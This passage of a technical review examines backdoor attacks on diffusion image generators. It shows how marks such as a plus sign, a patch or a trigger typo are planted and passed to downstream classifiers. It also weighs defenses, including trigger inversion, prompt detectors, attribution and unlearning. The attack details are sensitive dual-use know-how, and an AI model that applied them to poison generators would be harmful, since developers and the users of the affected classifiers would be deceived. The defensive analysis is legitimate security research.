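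The results also suggest that an attacker needs less control than the method seems to require. An attacker who controls only the data can do everything except change the loss, and that change added 7.8 points. Such an attacker can choose a sturdier pattern and supply unmarked pictures of other classes. A plain plus sign is already the same in every picture and bold enough to survive some blurring, but these comparisons used only COMBAT patterns.

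### Choosing how often the generator draws the mark

In TEMPO-Diffusion, an attack by Aiken and colleagues, the attacker trains the generator and can adjust how often it produces marked pictures. The training program mixes a small pattern into the noisy pictures during part of the denoising process. It trains the model to produce a marked picture in response to the pattern for one class and to ignore the pattern for all others.

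Marks appear even if nobody adds the pattern when the victim uses the model, presumably because ordinary noise sometimes resembles it. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, a pattern four pixels wide led to marks on roughly 15% of the pictures of the affected class. The rate was roughly 1% with a pattern eight pixels wide, which should occur by chance less often.

The marker was a magenta square eight pixels wide. The model drew it while filling in a missing region of an existing picture. Aiken and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CALISA. CALISA is their own collection of Canadian and American signs, with 40 classes of 1,000 training pictures each. They trained the classifiers only on generated pictures, so the marker rate is also the share of the class's training pictures that carry the marker.

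In the true-label version, a generated picture shows what the victim asked for, with the square on it. In the other versions, the picture shows the wrong class. Each cell gives the marker rate, followed by the share of marked test pictures that got the attacker's label. DDIM is a faster sampler than DDPM.

| Collection and sampler | True label | One wrong class | Any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
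| CIFAR-10, DDPM | 8.8% → 96.5% | 28.5% → 90.6% | 15.0% → 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | 10.2% → 49.2% | 18.0% → 69.7% | 11.7% → 69.4% |
| GTSRB, DDPM | 11.5% → 28.4% | 22.3% → 80.3% | 6.2% → 98.5% |
| GTSRB, DDIM | 10.9% → 17.6% | 21.9% → 98.5% | 7.8% → 79.0% |
| CALISA, DDPM | 11.7% → 64.4% | 2.7% → 100% | 18.4% → 86.9% |
| CALISA, DDIM | 13.3% → 28.6% | 3.9% → 53.8% | 14.8% → 96.5% |

Classifiers trained without poisoned pictures gave the attacker's label to about 11% of marked pictures on CIFAR-10 and less than 4% on the traffic signs. All the attacks therefore had some effect, but the attacks that used true labels were the least effective in five of the six rows. When a picture shows the wrong object, the square is the only feature that fits the label, so the classifier has to rely on it.

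The marker rates may be imprecise, because every DDIM rate in the table matches a whole number of pictures out of 128, which suggests a small sample. If so, the true rate behind the 10.2% could be from about 6% to 17%. Still, the number of marked pictures alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 96.5% and 49.2% on CIFAR-10. The faster sampler may also have produced the square less cleanly.

In the version of the attack with one wrong class, Aiken and colleagues wanted the square to fool the classifiers on only one kind of picture, but it often worked on other kinds too.

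### When a plain patch fails

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* provides the strongest evidence against easy transfer. The researchers reduced CIFAR-10 to 100 pictures per class and used Stable Diffusion to make four new versions of each. When they added a BadNets patch to some of the generated pictures without changing the labels, the classifier gave the attacker's label to only 12.5% of marked pictures. The average across six small datasets was 7.2%.

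They report a poison rate of 20% of the target class, counting real and generated pictures together. But the procedure they describe marks each generated picture with a probability of 20%, which would make the share 16%. Either way, the classifier saw only 80 to 100 marked pictures. They also tuned all the older attacks to be invisible, so the patch was probably much fainter than a magenta square.

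The paper's own attack adds the pattern during generation. Partway through denoising, the program slightly rescales and shifts the compressed picture by amounts chosen to influence a stand-in classifier. This fooled the final classifiers 98.3% of the time on the small CIFAR-10 set and 71.7% on average. People trying to find the altered picture among five did no better than chance. But the attacker has to interfere with the program that generates the pictures, so the result doesn't show what a generator would pass on from marked training data.

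The researchers argue that patterns applied to pixels work less well on generated pictures because those pictures remain easier to recognise. On one collection, a clean classifier's average confidence in the true class was 0.33 for marked real pictures and 0.45 for marked generated ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because on a collection of pet photographs the confidence rose only from 0.29 to 0.30, yet COMBAT's success rate fell from 18.1% to 4.4%.

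### One generator and many classifiers

A single poisoned generator could affect every developer who uses it. Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* by training 12 types of classifier on pictures from Stable Diffusion models with a planted backdoor. A likely spelling mistake triggers the backdoor. If the victim types "ct" instead of "cat", the model draws a different animal, such as a dog, with a special pattern on it, and the victim's program labels the picture "cat".

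The attack can succeed even when few prompts contain the trigger. It fooled one type of classifier trained on 10,000 generated pictures for CIFAR-10 50.3% of the time when 0.5% of the prompts contained the trigger, and 94.2% of the time when 2% did. With a different choice of trigger words, it succeeded between 97% and 99.6% of the time on seven types of CIFAR-10 classifier.

A simple label check stopped the version of the attack that used a plain, fixed patch. Another model checked whether each picture showed the object named on its label, and only 0.5% of the pictures with the patch passed. After this filtering, the patch made the classifier give the wrong label 3.4% of the time. Pictures with a pattern optimised to resemble the target class passed the check 97.2% of the time. The filter removes pictures whose label doesn't match the object, such as a dog labelled "cat", so it wouldn't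 remove a correctly labelled dog with a plus on it.

The attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 3, a flow-based model, with a 91.3% success rate at getting birds classified as cats. At first the pattern also appeared in ordinary pictures, and the researchers had to change the loss to prevent this.

### Is it enough to mark 15% of a class?

Suppose a generator puts a plus on 30% of its dogs, and generated pictures make up half of the dogs in a classifier's training set. If none of the real dogs has a plus, the marked share of the class is

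$$0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$$

The 5,000 real and 5,000 generated dog pictures include 1,500 marked ones. If the developer also doubles the other nine classes with generated pictures, the marked pictures make up only 1.5% of the training set.

The rarer the plus is in other pictures, the more strongly it indicates a dog. If no other picture has one, every plus belongs to a dog. If 1% of the remaining pictures contain a natural cross, 1,585 dogs and 900 other animals appear with a plus, so only 64% of the pictures with a plus show a dog. A plus that always appears in the same corner and colour would be easier to tell apart from natural crosses.

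When marked images keep their true labels and make up similar shares of the training data, published results range from almost no effect to almost complete success. A magenta square on 8.8% of a CIFAR-10 class succeeded 96.5% of the time, while one on 11.5% of a GTSRB class succeeded 28.4% of the time. A faint patch on 16% to 20% of a small CIFAR-10 class barely worked. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, stripes succeeded 76.3% of the time at a share of about 25%, assuming the generator kept the share unchanged.

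Pan and colleagues also trained classifiers on generated pictures, and the results give some reason for doubt. When 1% of the generator's training set was marked, most of the marked pictures the generator produced showed the right object, and the square almost never fooled the ImageNette classifier.

A 15% share could therefore be enough, especially with a bold plus and a large training set, but it doesn't guarantee success. The pattern, the sampler and the number of marked pictures all seem to matter, and none of these studies varied only the share.

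### What the victim has to do

The attack works only if the victim chooses the poisoned generator, asks it for the affected class and keeps the marked pictures. The victim is least likely to keep the pictures if the mark is a visible plus. If 30% of the dogs carry a plus, a person who looks at ten of them has a 97% chance of seeing at least one. The attack is more plausible if nobody checks the pictures, if the mark seems harmless or if the attacker uses a pattern that people can't see. The attacker must also be able to show the finished classifier a marked picture, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign.

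There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of how often developers train classifiers this way, though Al Nahian and colleagues write that practitioners often use generators made by others to produce training data. Aiken and colleagues cite research on generated training pictures for skin and tissue images, face recognition, factory inspection and traffic signs. Those studies show that the practice is well established in research, but not how many classifiers in everyday use depend on it.

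The risk is greatest where real pictures are scarce, because generated ones then make up most of the training set. One test in *Data-Chain Backdoor* used five real pictures and 800 generated ones per class. At that ratio, if a generator put a plus sign on 30% of its dogs, almost 30% of the training pictures of dogs would carry the marker. Developers have a good reason to use generated pictures, since adding them in this test raised accuracy by more than 10%.

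## Can marked images be found, or the marker removed?

A developer can look for a planted plus in the training pictures, the finished generator's output, or both. A bold plus is one of the easier marks to find. But many of the tools researchers have built against poisoned generators look for a trigger, which the simplest form of this attack doesn't have.

### Searching the training pictures

The simplest check is to look at a random sample. If 5% of the images in a collection carry a plus sign, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one marked image. At 0.01%, the share that Carlini and colleagues considered cheap to reach, the same chance requires a sample of about 30,000.

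A program can search for a mark that repeats across pictures. Suppose an attacker stamps a white plus (brightness 255) in the same place on 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures, where the average brightness would otherwise be 120. Averaging all the pictures then gives about 127 under the plus, an increase of 7 levels. If a pixel's brightness typically varies by 60 levels from picture to picture, chance shifts the average by only about 0.3 levels, so a faint plus shows up clearly in the average picture. If 1% of the pictures were marked, the increase would be 1.35 levels, which is still detectable, but at 0.1% it would probably be lost. If the attacker marked only dogs, the developer would have to average each class separately.

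Averaging fails when the mark appears in different places, as the logos of Jang and colleagues did. A program can instead cut the pictures into small pieces and look for ones that recur. That would find a stamp in any position, but also photographers' marks and white borders, so a person still has to decide which repetitions are suspicious.

Researchers have built many detectors for poisoned classifier data, and these often rely on the poisoned pictures having false labels. If an attacker stamps a plus on a picture of a church and labels it "dog", a program that compares pictures with labels can find the mismatch. A program can also train a classifier on the collection and check which part of each picture determines the answer. In the church picture, only the plus fits the label "dog". Even when the labels were false, the detectors Pan and colleagues tried sometimes did little better than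 guessing on the training pictures.

If the labels are true, there is no mismatch between image and label, and a classifier can recognise a marked dog from its face without using the plus. If the attacker spreads the plus evenly over all classes, it doesn't help predict any label, so these detectors have nothing to find. If only dogs carry it, the classifier may learn the plus as a shortcut, which a detector could find.

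### How many generated pictures should a developer check?

A developer who downloads a finished generator usually can't see the training pictures, but can generate as many new ones as needed. If the marker rate is $r$ and the pictures are independent, the chance of seeing at least one marker in $n$ pictures is $1-(1-r)^n$. For this to reach 95%, the developer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

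which is roughly 3 divided by the marker rate. The last column of the table allows for a reviewer who overlooks one marker in five.

| Marker rate | Pictures needed if the reviewer notices every marker | Pictures needed if the reviewer notices 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

If only one subject carries the plus and the developer doesn't know which, these numbers apply to each subject separately. At 59 pictures each, 1,000 subjects require 59,000 pictures. A program would have to do most of the checking, for example by averaging the output for each subject or searching it for recurring pieces.

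A single plus doesn't prove that an attacker planted it, since clean generators draw crosses too. Several identical pluses in the same corner of unrelated scenes are much stronger evidence. Finding none doesn't prove that the generator is clean. After 299 pictures without a plus, the developer can be fairly confident that pluses appear in fewer than 1% of pictures for those prompts, but the rate could still be 0.5%.

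Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) leave attacks that only poison the training set out of their study, *Diff-Cleanse*. They consider these attacks already manageable because defenders can check the text encoder or the distribution of generated pictures. For this they cite DisDet, which they describe elsewhere in the paper as a test of the starting noise. Such a test can't find a plus that appears without a trigger.

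### Why trigger inversion has nothing to find

Trigger inversion is a method for reconstructing an attacker's secret trigger from the model alone. Jiang and colleagues developed a version for models with triggers in the starting noise. Such a trigger makes the model produce the same picture, or the same kind of picture, every time, so their program searches for a pattern that makes the output less varied when added to the noise.

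The program starts with a candidate pattern, generates a batch of pictures from noise that contains it, and uses an existing image encoder to convert each picture into a list of numbers $z_i$. It then adjusts the pattern to reduce

$$\ell_s = 1-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(z_i,z_j)$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures and the cosine measures how similar two of them are. The loss is close to 0 when all the pictures look alike.

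Clean models also have patterns that make their output uniform, but the result is usually a plain colour or meaningless noise. To avoid these, the program adds a penalty for pictures that contain almost no detail or far too much. If at least half of the pictures generated with the final pattern are nearly identical, the program reports a backdoor. Jiang and colleagues tested the program on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, and its accuracy was between 97% and 100%, depending on the attack and the type of model. Without the penalty, accuracy fell to between 51% and 75%.

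The program also uses the reconstructed trigger to repair the model. It finds the channels (groups of weights) that matter most for triggered pictures and least for ordinary ones, removes 1% to 2% of them, and trains the model a little more. This almost eliminated the backdoors, but FID rose by about 3 to 4 points.

*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) describes PureDiffusion, which is designed for the same kind of attack but uses two other clues. A backdoored model gradually removes the trigger from the noisy picture as it draws the target, so PureDiffusion looks for a pattern that would cause this shift at many steps, not just the first. It also looks for a pattern that makes the model behave similarly from different starting noises. Truong and Le report near-perfect detection, including for complicated triggers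 that earlier tools missed. The method can also help an attacker, because the reconstructed trigger sometimes works better than the original.

A generator that puts a plus on some of its dogs does so from ordinary noise, so there is no planted trigger for either program to reconstruct or remove. The marked pictures also show different dogs in different places, so a search for uniform output would miss them. In the earlier toy case, brighter starting noise in the nine marker pixels did lead to a plus, so a defender could in principle search for noise that makes pluses more common. But the defender would need to know what the marker looks like, and could then simply count it in the output.

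### Detectors that check each prompt

Other tools filter prompts on a running service, trying to recognise and refuse those that contain a trigger. The test closest to the plus attack uses BadT2I's pixel backdoor, the patch tied to a trigger in the prompt.

In *UFID*, Guan, Hu and colleagues assume that the defender sees only the inputs and the finished pictures. For a text prompt, their tool adds unrelated phrases such as "Iron Man", generates a picture for each version, and measures how similar the pictures are. The pictures should vary unless a strong trigger overrides the added words. For noise triggers, the tool adds a little extra noise instead. It had an average AUROC of at least 0.99 against noise triggers and 0.89 against text triggers, where 0.5 is guessing.

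Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool is less effective when triggered pictures are as varied as ordinary ones. A patch in one corner causes this problem because the rest of the picture still follows the prompt.

Zhai, Li and colleagues developed NaviT2I in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*. It requires access to the model's internals. It blanks out the meaningful words in a prompt one at a time and measures how much the network's activity changes at the first denoising step, relative to the change in the encoded text. A word that changes the activity far more than the others may be a trigger. Because the tool doesn't need to finish any images, it took about 1.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 33 seconds for UFID.

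The most recent of these methods monitors the whole generation process. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, found that a trigger can cause sudden changes in the predicted noise from one step to the next. Their detector computes

$$\text{TNC}_t = \text{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}\big)$$

which is the average squared difference between the noise predictions at neighbouring steps. It flags a prompt if this value rises far enough above normal at any step it checks. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights, but the company that runs the model must hand over its noise predictions and 500 clean samples that define what is normal.

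The table gives AUROC scores for the BadT2I patch from two separate comparisons. In each pair, the first score is for a one-character trigger and the second is for a whole-sentence trigger.

| Detector | Test by Zhai and colleagues | Test by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| UFID | 0.476, 0.624 | 0.452, 0.603 |
| NaviT2I | 0.970, 0.897 | 0.954, 0.858 |
| *Backdoor Sentinel* detector | not included | 0.967, 0.958 |

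In both comparisons, UFID performs close to chance on a patch and NaviT2I works well. But on an attack that ties a replaced object to a personalised phrase, NaviT2I scores 0.998 in one comparison and 0.658 in the other. Wang and colleagues attribute the low score to a backdoor that acts later than the first step, although the two teams may have used different versions of the attack.

A detector can score well on balanced tests and still block mostly clean prompts when triggers are rare. Zhai and colleagues set NaviT2I's threshold at 1.2 standard deviations above the average score for clean prompts. If the scores follow the bell curve they assume, about 11.5% of clean prompts would exceed the threshold. On a service where one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, more than 99% of the blocked prompts would then be clean. A stricter threshold would block fewer clean prompts but miss more triggers.

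These detectors also depend on differences between triggered and ordinary prompts. A plus that needs no trigger can appear in images generated from ordinary prompts such as "a dog on grass". If the defender uses such prompts to establish what is normal, the marker becomes part of the baseline.

### Tracing the marker back to its source

A developer who has the training pictures and finds a plus in the output can look for the pictures that caused it. Training-data attribution tries to do this for any output by estimating how a generated picture would have differed if the model had never seen a particular training picture.

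Attribution methods try to identify which training pictures influenced a generated image, but their results are normally hard to check because nobody knows the true contributions. A generated dog's pose may come from one training picture and its fur from hundreds of others. A planted marker provides a known answer. If only 2,500 of 50,000 training pictures contain a plus, an attribution method given a generated plus should rank those 2,500 above the rest. A method that ranks pictures at random would place about five marked ones in its top 100.

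To test the method on a classifier, a researcher can use a marked picture of a church that the model labels "dog" and check whether the method identifies the marked training pictures that caused the mistake. A generated picture is harder to judge than a single label because it contains much more than the marker. A method that identifies unmarked training pictures of dogs in the same pose could correctly explain the dog but not help find the pictures marked with the plus. A fair test would apply the method only to the pixels of the plus.

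Dai and Gifford's (2023) generator results in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* come from a test with whole classes of handwritten digits, which they chose because the influence of single pictures is so hard to establish. They trained seven diffusion models on different combinations of seven digits, using each digit to train three of the models, and generated pictures by averaging the models' noise predictions. To measure the influence of the 3s, they removed the three models trained on 3s and repeated the generation from the same random noise.

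Removing the models that had seen the generated digit changed the result to another digit 93% of the time. But removing the models for a different digit also did so 43% of the time. Only four models remained after each removal, and Dai and Gifford couldn't tell how much of the 43% came from the smaller group. When they guessed that a picture showed its most influential class, they were right up to 62% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. The method therefore detects real influence, but it would also wrongly flag many pictures.

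The number of models needed grows slowly with the size of the collection, and nineteen are enough to give each of 50,000 pictures its own combination of models. A repeated marker can still be hard to trace. If the defender removes every model trained on a particular marked picture, the remaining models have been trained on many others with the same plus. The output may therefore hardly change, which makes each marked picture seem unimportant even though together they caused the marker to appear.

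Testing groups of pictures avoids this. Dai and Gifford note that their method can treat several pictures as one unit, and a developer could group pictures by the website or contributor that supplied them. If leaving out one contributor's pictures makes the plus disappear, the developer knows to check those pictures.

Once the developer knows what the marker looks like, an ordinary detector may be simpler than attribution. If it were right 98.2% of the time on both marked and unmarked pictures, like the weaker of the two detectors that Pan and colleagues trained, then in a collection of 50,000 with 2,500 marked pictures it would find 2,455 marked pictures and wrongly flag 855 others. Deleting everything it flags would leave 45 marked pictures among 46,690, or about 0.1%. The 855 unmarked pictures deleted would be a small loss in a collection of that size. A blended logo would be harder to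 detect than a plus, so more marked pictures would remain.

### What if some marked pictures remain?

The most direct repair is to delete the marked pictures and train a new generator from scratch. If the developer finds only 2,000 of the 2,500, the new collection has 48,000 pictures, of which 500 are marked. The marked share is

$$\frac{500}{48{,}000} \approx 1.04\%$$

If the plus is spread evenly over all subjects, the marker rate should fall from about 5% to about 1%, by the earlier mixture argument. The developer would then need 287 generated pictures instead of 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing the plus. An incomplete clean-up therefore makes the attack weaker but also harder to notice.

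After deletion, the share of marked pictures can be much larger within one class than in the whole collection. If all 2,500 marked pictures were among the 5,000 dogs, deleting 2,000 of them would leave 500 marked dogs out of 3,000. Marked pictures would again make up about 1% of the whole collection but 17% of the dogs, and guidance could raise the marker rate further. To bring the share for dogs below 1%, the developer would have to find all but 25 of the marked pictures.

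These figures are predictions based on the proportions in the data, and they assume the new model has not already learned the marker. A developer who only fine-tunes the poisoned generator on the cleaned collection can't assume this. Gu and colleagues found that their traffic-sign backdoor partly survived fine-tuning on clean pictures, although their model was a classifier.

### Removing a behaviour without starting again

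Training a large generator from scratch is expensive, so researchers also try to remove a behaviour from an existing one, which is called machine unlearning. In *Sealing The Backdoor*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025) planted BadT2I's patch in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then applied unlearning. They assume the defender knows the trigger and has the model's weights, but not the poisoned data or a clean copy of the model.

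The method relies on the backdoored model still drawing normal pictures when the trigger is absent. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives an ordinary prompt. Another copy, the student, receives the same prompt with the trigger added and is trained to predict the same noise as the teacher. The student also learns to match the teacher's cross-attention, which links each word to parts of the picture. The teacher has no attention map for the trigger word, so the researchers tried randomizing the student's attention for that word, suppressing it, or matching it to that of an unrelated word.

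The researchers generated pictures for 100 prompts with the trigger, and people judged whether the patch was gone. They did the same for a backdoor that turns pictures black and white.

| Method | Patch removed | Black-and-white style removed |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the trigger as if it were an unwanted concept | 20% | 59% |
| Fine-tune on the original, unpoisoned pictures | 97% | 81% |
| Match the teacher's noise predictions only | 97% | 90% |
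| Also scatter the trigger's attention | 100% | 85% |
| Also suppress the trigger's attention | 98% | 93% |
| Also match it to an unrelated word's attention | 45% | 76% |

The headline results of 100% and 93% therefore come from two different versions of the method. With 100 prompts, a perfect score is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and the difference between 97% and 100% could be chance. The results also omit how often the patch appeared before the repair. Still, the method clearly removed most of the backdoor, and it didn't need the full trigger. When the trigger was "New Trigger" and the defender knew only one of the words, the method removed the patch 95% or 99% of the time, depending on the word.

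This method has no teacher when the plus appears without a separate trigger. The model draws the plus in response to "dog", so removing "dog" from the prompt also removes the animal. *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (2025) proposes a related repair with the same limitation, because it finds the affected part of the picture by comparing clean and poisoned prompts.

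Wang and colleagues describe a repair that seems easier to adapt. A language model writes 100 variations on one prompt that their detector has flagged, and a separate reference model draws a normal picture for each variation. The repair then trains the poisoned model to make the predictions for flagged prompts that it should make for those normal pictures, concentrating on the steps where the backdoor acts. It also pushes apart the model's predictions for the normal and poisoned pictures.

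The table compares this repair with REFACT and UCE, two general methods for editing concepts in a model. It shows how often the BadT2I patch still appeared when the prompt contained the trigger, and the FID for ordinary prompts.

| Repair | One-character trigger: patch rate, FID | Sentence trigger: patch rate, FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 39.3 | 100%, 41.2 |
| REFACT | 0.5%, 39.4 | 74.5%, 41.2 |
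| UCE | 0.8%, 128.5 | 0.1%, 46.7 |
| *Backdoor Sentinel* repair | 0%, 43.5 | 0%, 46.6 |

The new repair was the only one that removed both versions of the patch without severe damage to ordinary pictures. However, it used an unusually good reference model, a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was the same model that the researchers had poisoned. A company that had a clean copy might prefer to switch to it, unless the company had added abilities to the poisoned model that it wanted to keep.

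For a plus tied to dogs, the developer could generate the flagged examples with the prompt "dog" and use a reference model that draws dogs without the plus. The repair doesn't require knowing which word causes the problem. But the attacks in the study all used triggers, and the repair concentrates on steps where a trigger disturbs the noise predictions. A plus that the model learned as a normal part of dogs may not disturb them.

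An attacker can also prepare for unlearning. *It is Hard to Unlearn Dogged Backdoor Samples in Diffusion Models* describes an attack that puts imperceptible triggers into a few training pictures so that their influence survives if the developer later tries to unlearn them. After existing unlearning methods were applied, the model could still draw supposedly erased content. In a test on Van Gogh's style, the attack succeeded 91% of the time. An ordinary plus is not designed to resist unlearning, so it may be easier to remove. A developer would still need to check the repaired generator's output, and ruling out a marker rate of 0.1% or higher with 95% confidence would take 2,995 pictures without a single plus.
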